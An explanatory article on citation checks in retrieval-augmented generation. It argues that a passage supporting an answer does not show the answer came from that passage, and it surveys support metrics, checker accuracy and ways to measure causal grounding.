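# Why a Supported Answer Need Not Come from the Retrieved Passage

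## Answers with sources: retrieval, memory and citation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes an answer. Companies use RAG in web search, customer support and medical question answering. Many of these systems also attach citations so that readers can open the source behind a sentence.

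People who test systems that cite retrieved passages often check whether the cited passage supports the answer. Passing this check is useful, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the passage. A language model also stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it can answer from those facts even when a passage in its input happens to agree. The answer would pass the check either way, so determining where it came from requires a different kind of evidence.

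### From a question to a cited answer

The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Before any question arrives, their system converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that lets a computer compare texts by meaning, and stores it in an index.

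Suppose someone asks, "What is the capital of Germany?" The system turns the question into a vector too and fetches the few passages whose vectors match it best. (Other systems match words instead, or do both and merge the two rankings.) One of the passages reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin." The system puts the question and all the retrieved passages into the model's input. The retrieved passages are called the context. The model then writes its answer a word or word fragment at a time, and each piece depends on the whole input and on the weights. Nothing in this step confines the model to the context, even if it is instructed to use only the passages, because that instruction is just more text in the input.

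Newer systems follow the fixed order less strictly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews "agentic" designs, in which the model's output determines whether a search happens, what the query is and when the searching stops. These systems still use the same components, which are a question, some passages and a model with weights.

The last step is citation, which links a statement in the answer to a passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) describes different ways systems produce that link. Some systems have the model answer without any documents and then search for something that supports the answer. Others show the model passages first but still choose the citations through a separate search afterwards, which may return documents that were never in the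 model's input. In both designs, the citation cannot be a record of how the model reached its answer, because the system picks the source after the answer is finished. In a third design, the model writes citation markers along with the answer, for passages that were in its input. Such a marker may point to the passage the model used, but Wallat and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed.

Checking a citation also requires identifying the claim it is attached to. A claim is one factual statement that is complete enough to check on its own. In one of their examples, a system answers a question about the world's biggest penguin and puts a citation marker right after the word "tallest". The reader has to check the claim that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world, because the word alone can't be checked against a document. Similarly, when a system answers the Germany question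 with only "Berlin", the claim is that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

### Facts in the weights

Lewis and colleagues called the weights of their answer-writing model its parametric memory, after "parameters", the technical word for weights. The term covers any information a model can produce from its trained weights without being given a document.

The obvious way to measure parametric memory is to test a model without documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) tested models with no retrieved passage in their input. It compared this to a closed-book exam, and answering with retrieval to an open-book one. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the best closed-book model scored 35.2, while the best retrieval system in the comparison scored 41.5. On another set, WebQuestions, the closed-book model was slightly ahead,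 at 42.8 against 42.4. That model had about 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Recent scores are higher, though they vary a lot between models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tools on deliberately difficult factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of them correctly and GPT 5 mini 16.0%. With a search tool, on a separate set of questions, the same two models scored 83.8% and 67.9%. Because the questions differ, the gap between a model's two scores means little, but a model that does well with search may be able to recall many facts without it or very few. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from another recall test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, on which Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in autumn 2026, at 68%.

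Fixed question sets test only a sample of what a model can state. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, instead had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without retrieval, then checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and other web sources. In a random sample, the sources supported 68.4% of the claims. They neither confirmed nor refuted another 30.5%, which could be obscure knowledge or plausible invention.

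Some developers plan for this division between memory and search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a model that its makers deploy with a search tool, describes the aim of training broad factual knowledge into the weights and using search for rare facts and recent information. Such a system is meant to answer common questions from memory, whether or not a search also runs.

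### The same facts in both places

For public knowledge, a model's memory mostly holds the same facts as the retrieved documents, so a supported answer may come from either. Wikipedia is both the standard retrieval collection in RAG research and standard training material. Cheng and colleagues required every answer in their closed-book test to appear in Wikipedia because its content is "widely assumed to be a significant component of the training corpora" of all language models.

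That is an assumption, since most developers don't publish their training data. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could measure the overlap for nanochat, a family of small models, because its pretraining corpus of about 97 million web documents is fully public. For each question in two common test sets, they searched the corpus for a hundred candidate documents and kept those that contained the answer as a string of text. A second model then removed coincidental matches. For example, the answer to a question about who won the NCAA women's basketball the year before is South Carolina, and one document contained that name only because it mentioned another team's loss to South Carolina. After this filtering, they had found a document in the training data that answers the question for 66.2% of the 3,610 Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the 10,570 items from SQuAD, a set of questions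 written about Wikipedia passages. As a check, they gave a nanochat model the questions with no such document, closed-book, and it got 0.8% and 1.5% of them right. The true overlap could be somewhat larger, because a search limited to a hundred candidates will miss some documents.

A fact's presence in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can recall it. On the Natural Questions items whose answers were in the corpus, the largest nanochat models, at 2.2 billion parameters, answered about a quarter correctly closed-book and about half with a relevant passage in the input. The smallest, at 561 million, answered under 1% correctly closed-book. Very frequent facts, such as the capital of Germany, are easier to recall. For the larger models, accuracy was more than twice as high on answers that appeared in more than fifty training documents as on answers that appeared in one to five.

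A model's memory can overlap with retrieved passages only on material its training data covered. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without search tools. Given four attempts at each question, MiniMax M2.5 still solved 44.5% of BrowseComp, a test meant to require long web searches. No model reached 2% on 335 new questions that hinge on obscure facts from the preceding 90 days. Questions about a company's private files should be more like these new questions, and such files are a large part of what people want RAG for. But Tang and colleagues point out that researchers test agentic systems almost entirely on public collections older than the models, so "part of every score is recall rather than retrieval".

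### Berlin, twice

Wallat and colleagues use the question about Germany's capital to show that a supported answer need not come from the retrieved passage. In each of two imagined runs, the system has retrieved the passage "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and numbered it 1.

In one run, the model takes the answer from passage 1 and cites that passage. In the other, the model produces "Berlin" from its weights, without using the passage. It then searches the context for text that matches the answer, finds passage 1, and cites it.

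Both runs print "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]." The question, passage, answer and citation are identical, so no one can tell the runs apart from those four items alone. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) treat this as a general problem for RAG because retrieval collections often cover the same sources as the training data.

A model can draw on both the retrieved passage and its memory in one answer, so treating them as two separate runs is a simplification. Lewis and colleagues saw signs of this in 2020, when their system wrote quiz clues about Hemingway that named two of his novels. The retrieved documents mattered for the first word or so of each title, and then their influence levelled off, which suggested that the model could finish the title unaided. To test this, the researchers gave the opening words "The Sun" to a model of the same type with no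 retrieval, and it continued with "The Sun Also Rises". When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, their system still got 11.8% of Natural Questions items right. Some of that must be memory, though perhaps not all, since a document can hold useful clues without stating the answer.

### True, supported, derived

Whether the Berlin answer is true, whether the passage supports it, and whether it came from the passage are three separate questions. The answer is true if its claim matches the world. It is supported if someone who accepts the passage would have to accept the claim; in practice, a classifier or a second language model usually scores this. It came from the passage if the passage's content influenced the model when it produced the claim.

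An answer can be true but unsupported by the passage cited for it. Suppose the system retrieves a second passage, "Berlin has the best night-life", and the model cites it for the answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The answer is true, but the passage doesn't say which city is the capital.

Mismatches of this sort seem to be common in deployed systems. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that the AI company Oumi examined 1,609 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and also had every claim backed by the cited text. The remaining 52% were correct with at least one unsupported claim. A single unsupported detail was enough to put a correct summary in this group, because Oumi judged correctness on the answer alone but support on every claim.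 Oumi also compared the claims with the fragments of text that Google's links point to, and a page may hold the missing support elsewhere. Google objects that the question set contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. The errors would affect the 91% accuracy figure more than the verdicts on support.

An answer can also be false even when the cited page fully supports it, because the page itself can be false. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC podcast host Thomas Germain explains that he had heard changing what AI tools tell people was as easy as publishing a blog post, so he decided to try it. He put an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, naming himself the winner of a South Dakota championship that never took place. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first and cited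 his win, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint from The New York Times.

The third question matters even when an answer is both true and supported. Readers use a citation to decide how far to trust an answer, but a source's reputation is little help in judging an answer that didn't come from it. The people who run a RAG system also expect to correct its answers by correcting its documents, but an answer that comes from the model's weights may stay the same.

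## What a support check measures

A support check compares a claim with a passage. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition behind many of these checks. It defines a statement as "Attributable to Identified Sources" (AIS) if a reader of the source would agree to put "according to this source" in front of it.

### "According to P, s"

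In the definition, s is a sentence that a reader can understand on its own once they know the date it refers to. P is one or more parts of a collection of documents, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the system must provide it along with s. A "generic hearer", meaning an idealized ordinary reader, must then affirm "According to P, s" at the confidence level the evaluator has chosen.

The paper's main example is a conversation about George Harrison of the Beatles. A user asks about his first solo album, and the system answers that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence by itself, because "he" could be anyone. So the definition applies to the sentence's full meaning in the conversation, which is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his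 album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release. The paragraph doesn't state his age at the time, but the sentence passes because a reader can work it out from the two dates.

How much inference to allow is partly a matter of judgment. A reader can add running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only if they know that those three films make up the trilogy. Because people may decide such cases differently, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output and took the majority view. The annotators first saw the output without the source and answered whether they could understand all the information in it. If they could, they then saw the source and answered whether it supported all that information, answering "no"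 if even one detail was wrong.

The check does not measure how the system arrived at s. If the system had recalled Harrison's age from memory and attached the Wikipedia paragraph afterwards, the annotators would have to give the same verdict.

The paper's formal definition of attribution doesn't require the system to have used the source while writing, and an annotator who sees only the finished text couldn't check whether it did. The introduction can suggest otherwise, because it describes attribution as "the accurate use of source documents to support generated text". The word "use" fits some of the paper's tasks, such as summarizing a news article, where the output is supposed to come from the source.

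### Replacing the annotators with a classifier

Human ratings are expensive, so Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, also tested an automatic substitute called AutoAIS. It relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For each answer, AutoAIS works as follows:

1. The cited passage becomes the premise.
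2. The question and the answer together become the hypothesis, since "Berlin" alone isn't a claim.
3. Both texts go into a version of T5, a Google language model, with 11 billion parameters and extra training on NLI examples.
4. The evaluator reads off the probability that the model assigns to the label for "entailed", a number between 0 and 1.
5. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as attributable (1), and anything lower counts as not attributable (0).

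A system's score is the average over all n test questions:

score = (1/n) × Σ AutoAIS(xᵢ, aᵢ, cᵢ)

Here x is the question, a is the answer and c is the cited passage. The classifier takes only these three texts as input. It doesn't receive the answering model's weights, the other passages in that model's context or any record of how the model produced the answer. In the two Berlin runs from the previous section, x, a and c are the same, so AutoAIS gives both runs the same score. Bohnet and colleagues could therefore apply the test even to systems that write the answer first and search for a passage afterwards.

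### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduces ALCE, a benchmark for longer answers, which may have several sentences with several citations each. ALCE scores citations in two ways, both using an NLI classifier that is also an 11-billion-parameter T5. The classifier's output, φ(premise, hypothesis), is 1 if it finds that the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

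Citation recall is scored for each sentence and is unrelated to a model recalling facts from memory. A sentence s scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it scores 0. An answer's recall is the average score of its sentences.

Citation precision scores each citation and penalizes irrelevant ones. A citation c is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence s alone (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other cited passages support s without it (φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1). A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

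As an example, take three passages about George Harrison:

- Passage A: "George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943."
- Passage B: "Harrison's first solo album, Wonderwall Music, came out in November 1968."
- Passage C: "Harrison played lead guitar in the Beatles."

A system writes an answer of three sentences and cites these passages:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
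| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. | B | 1 | B: 1 |
| Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0 |
| Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

The second sentence needs both dates, so neither A nor B supports it alone. Removing either one breaks the support, so both count as relevant. C adds nothing, and A and B are enough without it, so C is irrelevant. The third sentence fails whether or not it is true, because B doesn't mention Bombay, so its citation fails too. Two of the three sentences have a recall of 1, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. Three of the five citations have a precision of 1, so citation precision is 3/5, or 60%.

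The precision rule has a known flaw. If a passage supports part of a sentence and the other cited passages cover that part too, the rule counts the passage as irrelevant, although many readers would accept the citation. The NLI classifier outputs only "entails" or "doesn't entail", so it can't detect partial support.

High citation scores are also easy to get. Gao and colleagues used the top retrieved passage, unchanged, as the answer and cited it as the source. This method scored 99.4% on both citation measures, but its responses contained only 35.1% of the short answers that a good response should cover. ALCE therefore reports correctness and fluency separately.

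### The checkers in use in 2025 and 2026

Small NLI classifiers are still common. Many are built on DeBERTa, a family of compact language models, and *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes combining several of them to check citations in scientific reports. Other checkers are somewhat larger and trained only to judge whether a source supports a claim. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, for example, was trained on synthetic examples written by a much larger model, and it outperformed far bigger models when it was released, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

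Another approach is to ask a general language model whether the text supports the answer. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), on a system that answers questions from UK clinical guidelines, includes the prompt for this check. The model receives the retrieved text and a series of statements, and must return 1 for each statement that "can be directly inferred" from the text and 0 for each that can't.

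In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard by November.

### How closely the scores match human judgment

Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS with human ratings of 1,000 answers from each of many systems. Across systems, AutoAIS scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ratings, compared with only 0.45 for the share of answers that exactly match a reference answer. For individual answers within a system, the correlation between AutoAIS and human ratings was much lower and varied more, and the researchers advise against reading much into individual scores.

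Both results can be true at once because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances cancel out in an average. Suppose 50 of a system's 100 answers are supported. If the classifier wrongly rejects ten of those and wrongly accepts ten of the unsupported answers, it gives the system the correct score of 50%, even though 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong.

The averages become less reliable once a system uses the checker to choose its own output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one question set, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but human-judged recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Many systems now include such a step. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system with a built-in NLI classifier. Removing the classifier lowered a combined score for citation recall and precision from 77.7 to 68.9, while answer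 correctness stayed at 41.6.

On English answers, the ALCE classifier matched human judgments for 85.1% of sentences on citation recall and 77.6% of citations on precision. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) ran the same classifier on other languages. It matched human labels about 85% of the time in Finnish, Japanese and Russian, but only 50.0% of the time in Telugu and 33.8% in Bengali. When everything was first translated into English, agreement was above 80% in all five languages.

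Newer checkers still make many mistakes on hard material. The LLM-AggreFact benchmark has 29,320 human-labeled test claims from eleven datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gets 50%. In November 2026, the best published average was about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checker called GauntletScore, report 79.51% for their own system. On a sample of about a tenth of the claims, a general-purpose frontier model with a single prompt got 79.6%, so the more elaborate system had no clear advantage. Results also depend heavily on the dataset, and the leading systems all score around 60% on one set of expert questions and around 90% on one that tests chains of reasoning.

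Two checkers with similar scores can make different mistakes. On that sample, one decision model accepted 89.5% of the supported claims but rejected only 67.8% of the unsupported ones. The frontier model judged just under 80% of each kind correctly.

Agreement can be higher on narrower tasks. For *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators labelled 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a quote, and the language-model judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4% and with the other on 88.6%. The annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%, so the judge had little room to do better. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), agreement between three judges and two annotators ranged from 80.4% to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement.

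In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a judge assessed 80 claims from long research reports. They agreed only 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim, and the judge accepted the claim in 85% of the disagreements. Agreement rose to 75% after the researchers left out one system's claims because they were hard to interpret.

Some evaluations don't compare the judges with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) scores eight judges against reference labels from a panel of six language models. A high score there shows agreement with other models, which may make the same mistakes.

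The strictness of the checker can matter more than the system under test. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same cited answers to scientific questions. The share of unsupported citations came out at about 3% with one checker and about 18% with another. They also tried the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels:

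| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa NLI classifier | 25% | 97% |

Most of this large difference seems to come from the cutoff each checker uses rather than from its quality. Goo and colleagues had continuous scores, not just yes-or-no verdicts, for AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and the DeBERTa classifier, and by those scores the three separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. A cutoff of 0.5 is a convention, and it can be lenient for one model and harsh for another. A support rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also names the checker and the cutoff.

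All of these are errors in judging whether a passage supports a claim. A balanced accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of the claims came from the passages or that 20% came from memory. Even a perfect checker would correctly pass both Berlin runs, because the passage supports the answer in both.

### Faithful, grounded, attributed

The usual names for support scores, "attribution", "faithfulness" and "groundedness", make it easy to forget that a supported answer need not come from the retrieved passage. In everyday English, all three words suggest that one thing came from another. Attributing a painting to Rembrandt means claiming that he painted it, a faithful translation is made from the original, and an opinion grounded in experience comes from that experience. As names for support scores, the words mean only that one text entails another.

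"Attribution" is in the name of AIS, and Gao and colleagues describe AIS as a measure of how "faithful" a text is to its sources. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks checkers by "grounded factuality", which also means whether a document supports a claim. "Faithfulness" is probably the most common of these terms. The judge's prompt in the clinical-guidelines system defines it as whether the statement follows from the text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) describes an annotator who labelled summary sentences "Faithful" if the source document supported them. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports "faithfulness" for medical answers, based on an NLI classifier and a database of biomedical facts. In *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025), a retrieval error can make an answer "unfaithful" to the retrieved passages, so the term there refers to whether the texts match.

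A paper can reasonably use "faithful" to mean that documents support an answer if it defines the word, but other researchers, and sometimes the same ones, use it to mean influence. Qi and colleagues use "answer faithfulness" for whether retrieved documents support an answer, then ask whether the attributions are faithful, meaning whether the documents influenced the model.

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) show how this can mislead a reader. (Their evaluation method is unrelated to the VeriCite system above.) They gave four language models 500 biomedical questions with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and asked for answers with citations. A DeBERTa NLI classifier then checked whether each citation supported its sentence. They call the share of citations that passed "citation faithfulness", and it was only 27–41% with three or five abstracts per question.

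The figure may be low partly because the classifier is strict. The DeBERTa classifier that Goo and colleagues tested accepted only a quarter of the claims that people considered supported. If VERICITE's classifier is nearly as strict on medical text, the true support rate could be much higher. Strictness might also help explain why supplying the correct documents did little to improve the score, although Ma and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how the models cite.

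Even with a perfect classifier, 27–41% wouldn't be the share of citations that point to an abstract the model used. Some supported citations may be attached to medical facts the model learned in training, and the model may have misreported some abstracts it did use, which would leave those citations unsupported.

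## What "derived from the passage" means, and why support does not show it

Counting the citations that point to a passage the model used requires a definition of "used". A model used a passage for a claim if the claim is causally grounded in it, meaning that the passage's content influenced the model when it produced the claim. Being in the input isn't enough, because a model processes every passage it receives, including those that make no difference to the answer.

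Suppose someone edits the retrieved passage about Germany so that it names Bonn as the capital. If the model now answers "Bonn", its answer depends on the passage. If it answers "Berlin" whatever city the passage names, the passage probably had little effect on the answer.

Influence can also be partial. A model might give "Berlin" a probability of 97% without the passage and 99.9% with it. The passage then influenced the answer somewhat, though the model would almost certainly have given it anyway. Causal grounding is also a property of a particular run, so the same claim, with the same passage retrieved, may be causally grounded when one model writes it and not when another does.

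### Faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues build causal influence into their definition of a faithful citation. A citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The cited passage is among those the system retrieved and gave to the model as context.
2. The passage supports the claim.
3. The passage causally affected the claim.

A support check tests only the second condition. Meeting that condition makes a citation correct, but not necessarily faithful. The first condition is easy to check from a system's logs. It excludes invented references and passages that the system finds in a separate search after finishing the answer, unless they were already in the context. The third condition is hard to check.

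The conditions apply to the full claim, not just to the words beside the citation marker. An earlier version of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applied them to the printed statement. The change matters for statements like "tallest" in the penguin example, which no one can check in isolation.

Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is abstract, so they add two more concrete requirements for a faithful citation. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as a second document or its memory. Adding irrelevant documents to the context should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. Failing either requirement counts against a citation, but meeting both doesn't prove that it is faithful. The researchers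 tested only the second requirement because they considered current tools too weak to follow a model's route to its answer.

They also argue that a claim from memory should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. This conflicts with a common way of scoring citations. In ALCE, the benchmark described earlier, a sentence without a citation gets a citation recall of 0, so a system that left claims from memory uncited would lose points.

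Other researchers have started to use the definition, sometimes with small changes. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for sustainable finance, lists the same three conditions but words the third more strictly, requiring the model to have used the document "rather than relying on its internal parametric memory". That wording leaves it unclear how to classify a claim that came from both.

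### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers use "attribution" in two senses, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) name separately in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support an output, and contributive attribution identifies sources that influenced the model in producing it.

Each kind has its own evaluators, functions that score a source s against a piece of output z. The corroborative evaluator closest to a support check is textual entailment, which scores s as 1 if z follows from s and 0 otherwise.

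The contributive counterpart is counterfactual textual entailment, which compares the model with an imagined copy trained on the same data minus s. It works as follows:

1. The original model answers a question. Asked for the diameter of the moon, it writes "3,475 kilometers". This is z.
2. The copy trained without s answers the same question. Its answer is y′.
3. If z follows from y′, then s scores 0, because the model would have made the same claim without it. If z doesn't follow from y′, then s scores 1.

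If the copy answers "3,475,000 meters", it makes the same claim in different units, so s didn't contribute to the claim. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the exact figure is gone, so s did contribute. Another type of contributive evaluator measures the change in loss, which is roughly how improbable the original answer is under the model. Loss can change a lot when only the wording differs, so Worledge and colleagues recommend more work on evaluators that compare meanings.

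Both entailment evaluators test whether z follows from another text. The corroborative evaluator uses the source as that text, while the contributive evaluator uses an answer the model would have given in other circumstances, so only the contributive evaluator requires information about the model. Worledge and colleagues note that the set of corroborating sources is "independent of the model itself", so the same set would apply if a different model produced the same output.

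Their definition of contributive attribution covers only training data. In an appendix, they suggest asking a similar question about material in the prompt, namely what the model would have written without it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) later extended the term to parts of the context, and *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) extended it to the choice between context and memory.

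| Authors | Possible sources | When a source is contributive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worledge and colleagues | Documents in the training data | A model trained without the document would answer differently |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Sentences or other parts of the context | The same model would be less likely to write the statement without that part |
| Brink and colleagues | The context as a whole, or memory as a whole | It was the dominant source of the output |

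An answer can derive from a document in one of these senses but not another. Suppose the Wikipedia article on Berlin was in a model's training data, and a system also retrieves it for the question about Germany's capital. If the model answers from memory, the article may have contributed through training while the retrieved copy, which is the one that matters for causal grounding, contributed nothing.

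### Having a reason and believing for it

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief, has a similar distinction. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes it as the difference between having reasons for believing something and believing it for those reasons. For example, a detective might have proof of a suspect's guilt in her files but believe he is guilty only because she dislikes him. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, calls such a belief merely justifiable, and says that it becomes justified only when the person bases it on the reasons. Philosophers disagree about what this "basing relation" is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports that most analyses require the reason to cause the belief. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, also describes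 an account in which a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. A support check is like an inspection of the detective's files, which would find the proof but wouldn't show why she believes he is guilty. The comparison holds whether or not language models have beliefs, because a model's output can also be caused by something other than the passage that supports it.

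### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading origin from a support score has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A support score depends only on the passage and the claim.
2. Reading and recall can produce the same claim beside the same passage.
3. Therefore the score is the same in both cases, and nobody can use it to tell them apart.

The first premise is true of most support checks by design. For example, the NLI judge in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a paper on small research agents, scores only whether the cited source entails the claim. The paper notes that a system can score high while citing the wrong sources.

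Some checks use a little more than the passage and the claim. AutoAIS also takes the question as input, and a judge may be given the rest of the answer, but the question and the rest of the answer are the same in both Berlin runs. A language-model judge may also give different verdicts on the same passage and claim, but this noise is unrelated to how the answering model arrived at the claim.

A language-model judge may accept a claim because it matches what the judge learned in training, even though the passage doesn't quite state it. The score then depends on the judge's knowledge as well as the two texts, but still not on the run that produced the claim. This error would also make the score less useful as evidence of origin, because the judge would accept more well-known facts, which the answering model is especially likely to recall.

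The first premise would be false for a checker that also received data about the run, such as the model's internal activations or its answer without the passage, but such a checker would measure more than support.

The second premise requires the model to know a fact that the passage also contains. The Berlin runs are imagined, so they don't show how common this is. Brink and colleagues offer some evidence. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, selected up to three names from each passage, and tested whether three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could supply the names without seeing the passage. The models could do so roughly half the time. For those names, a model given the passage could reach the same answer by reading or by recall. Larger models should be able to recall a greater share of names.

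An answer that repeats a strange phrase or a typing error from a passage probably came from that passage. But short factual claims leave little room for such traces. When Wallat and colleagues examined the answers of Command-R+, a model built for RAG, half of the cited spans were no longer than about four tokens (words or parts of words). Even a long exact match can mislead if the passage was also in the training data, because the model may have memorized it. The premise is only that reading and recall *can* give the same claim, so it holds even though they sometimes don't.

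The same conclusion holds for any two runs with the same claim and passage. A more accurate checker wouldn't help, because it would correctly give both runs the same score. The origin of a claim therefore has to be measured separately. It doesn't follow that most supported claims come from memory, or that nobody can find out where they came from. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that separately records whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a retrieved document changes the answer or its citations.

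### When a pass is still evidence

The argument compares runs in which the claim and the passage are identical. Over many different claims, reading may produce supported claims more often than recall does, and then a pass is some evidence that a claim came from the context. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the size of the update:

P(context | pass) = P(pass | context) × P(context) / [P(pass | context) × P(context) + P(pass | memory) × P(memory)]

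P(context) is the prior probability, before any support check, that the claim came from the context. P(pass | context) is the share of claims read from the context that pass the check, and P(pass | memory) is the same share for recalled claims. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. For simplicity, each claim in the example has only one origin.

If 600 of 1,000 claims about well-known public facts came from the context and 400 from memory, the prior probability that a claim came from the context is 60%. If 95% of the claims from the context and 90% of those from memory are supported, then 570 and 360 claims pass the check, respectively. Of those 930 claims, about 61% came from the context, so passing the check raises the probability by about one percentage point.

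Now suppose the claims concern a company's private files or something that happened yesterday. Memory can supply only a guess or an outdated fact, which will rarely match the passage. If 5% of the 400 claims from memory are supported, 20 of them pass, and 570 of the 590 passes came from the context. A pass now raises the probability that the context was the source from 60% to about 97%.

| Illustrative case | Claims from context that pass | Claims from memory that pass | Probability of context before the check | After a pass | After a fail |
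| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known public fact | 570 of 600 | 360 of 400 | 60% | 61% | 43% |
| Private or very recent fact | 570 of 600 | 20 of 400 | 60% | 97% | 7% |

The important quantity is the ratio between the two support rates, which is 95 to 90, or about 1.06, in the first case and 95 to 5, or 19, in the second. The ratio is close to 1 for public facts because the search is designed to find passages that answer the question, and a correct answer from memory will usually agree with them.

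The checker's mistakes bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of supported claims but also 30% of unsupported ones. In the private-file case, it would pass 87% of the claims from the context and 33% of the others, so a pass would raise the probability that a claim came from the context to only about 80%.

The prior also depends on the kind of claim. For a private fact, it should often start above 60%, since the model has little to recall. Even the text of a passage gives a weak hint. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on the text alone to predict whether an example called for recall or reading, and got F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The recall examples contained more broad terms, such as countries and nationalities, while the reading examples contained more towns and personal details.

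If the cited passage was never in the model's input, for example because the system searched for sources only after finishing the answer, the prior probability that the answer was derived from the passage is zero. Passing a support check cannot raise that probability.

### A passage that the model read but didn't need

A claim can come from both the context and the model's memory, so sorting claims into one or the other leaves some out. For example, a model may read in a passage that Berlin is the capital of Germany and also be able to recall it. The model gives the same answer without the passage, but that doesn't show whether the passage contributed to the answer when it was there.

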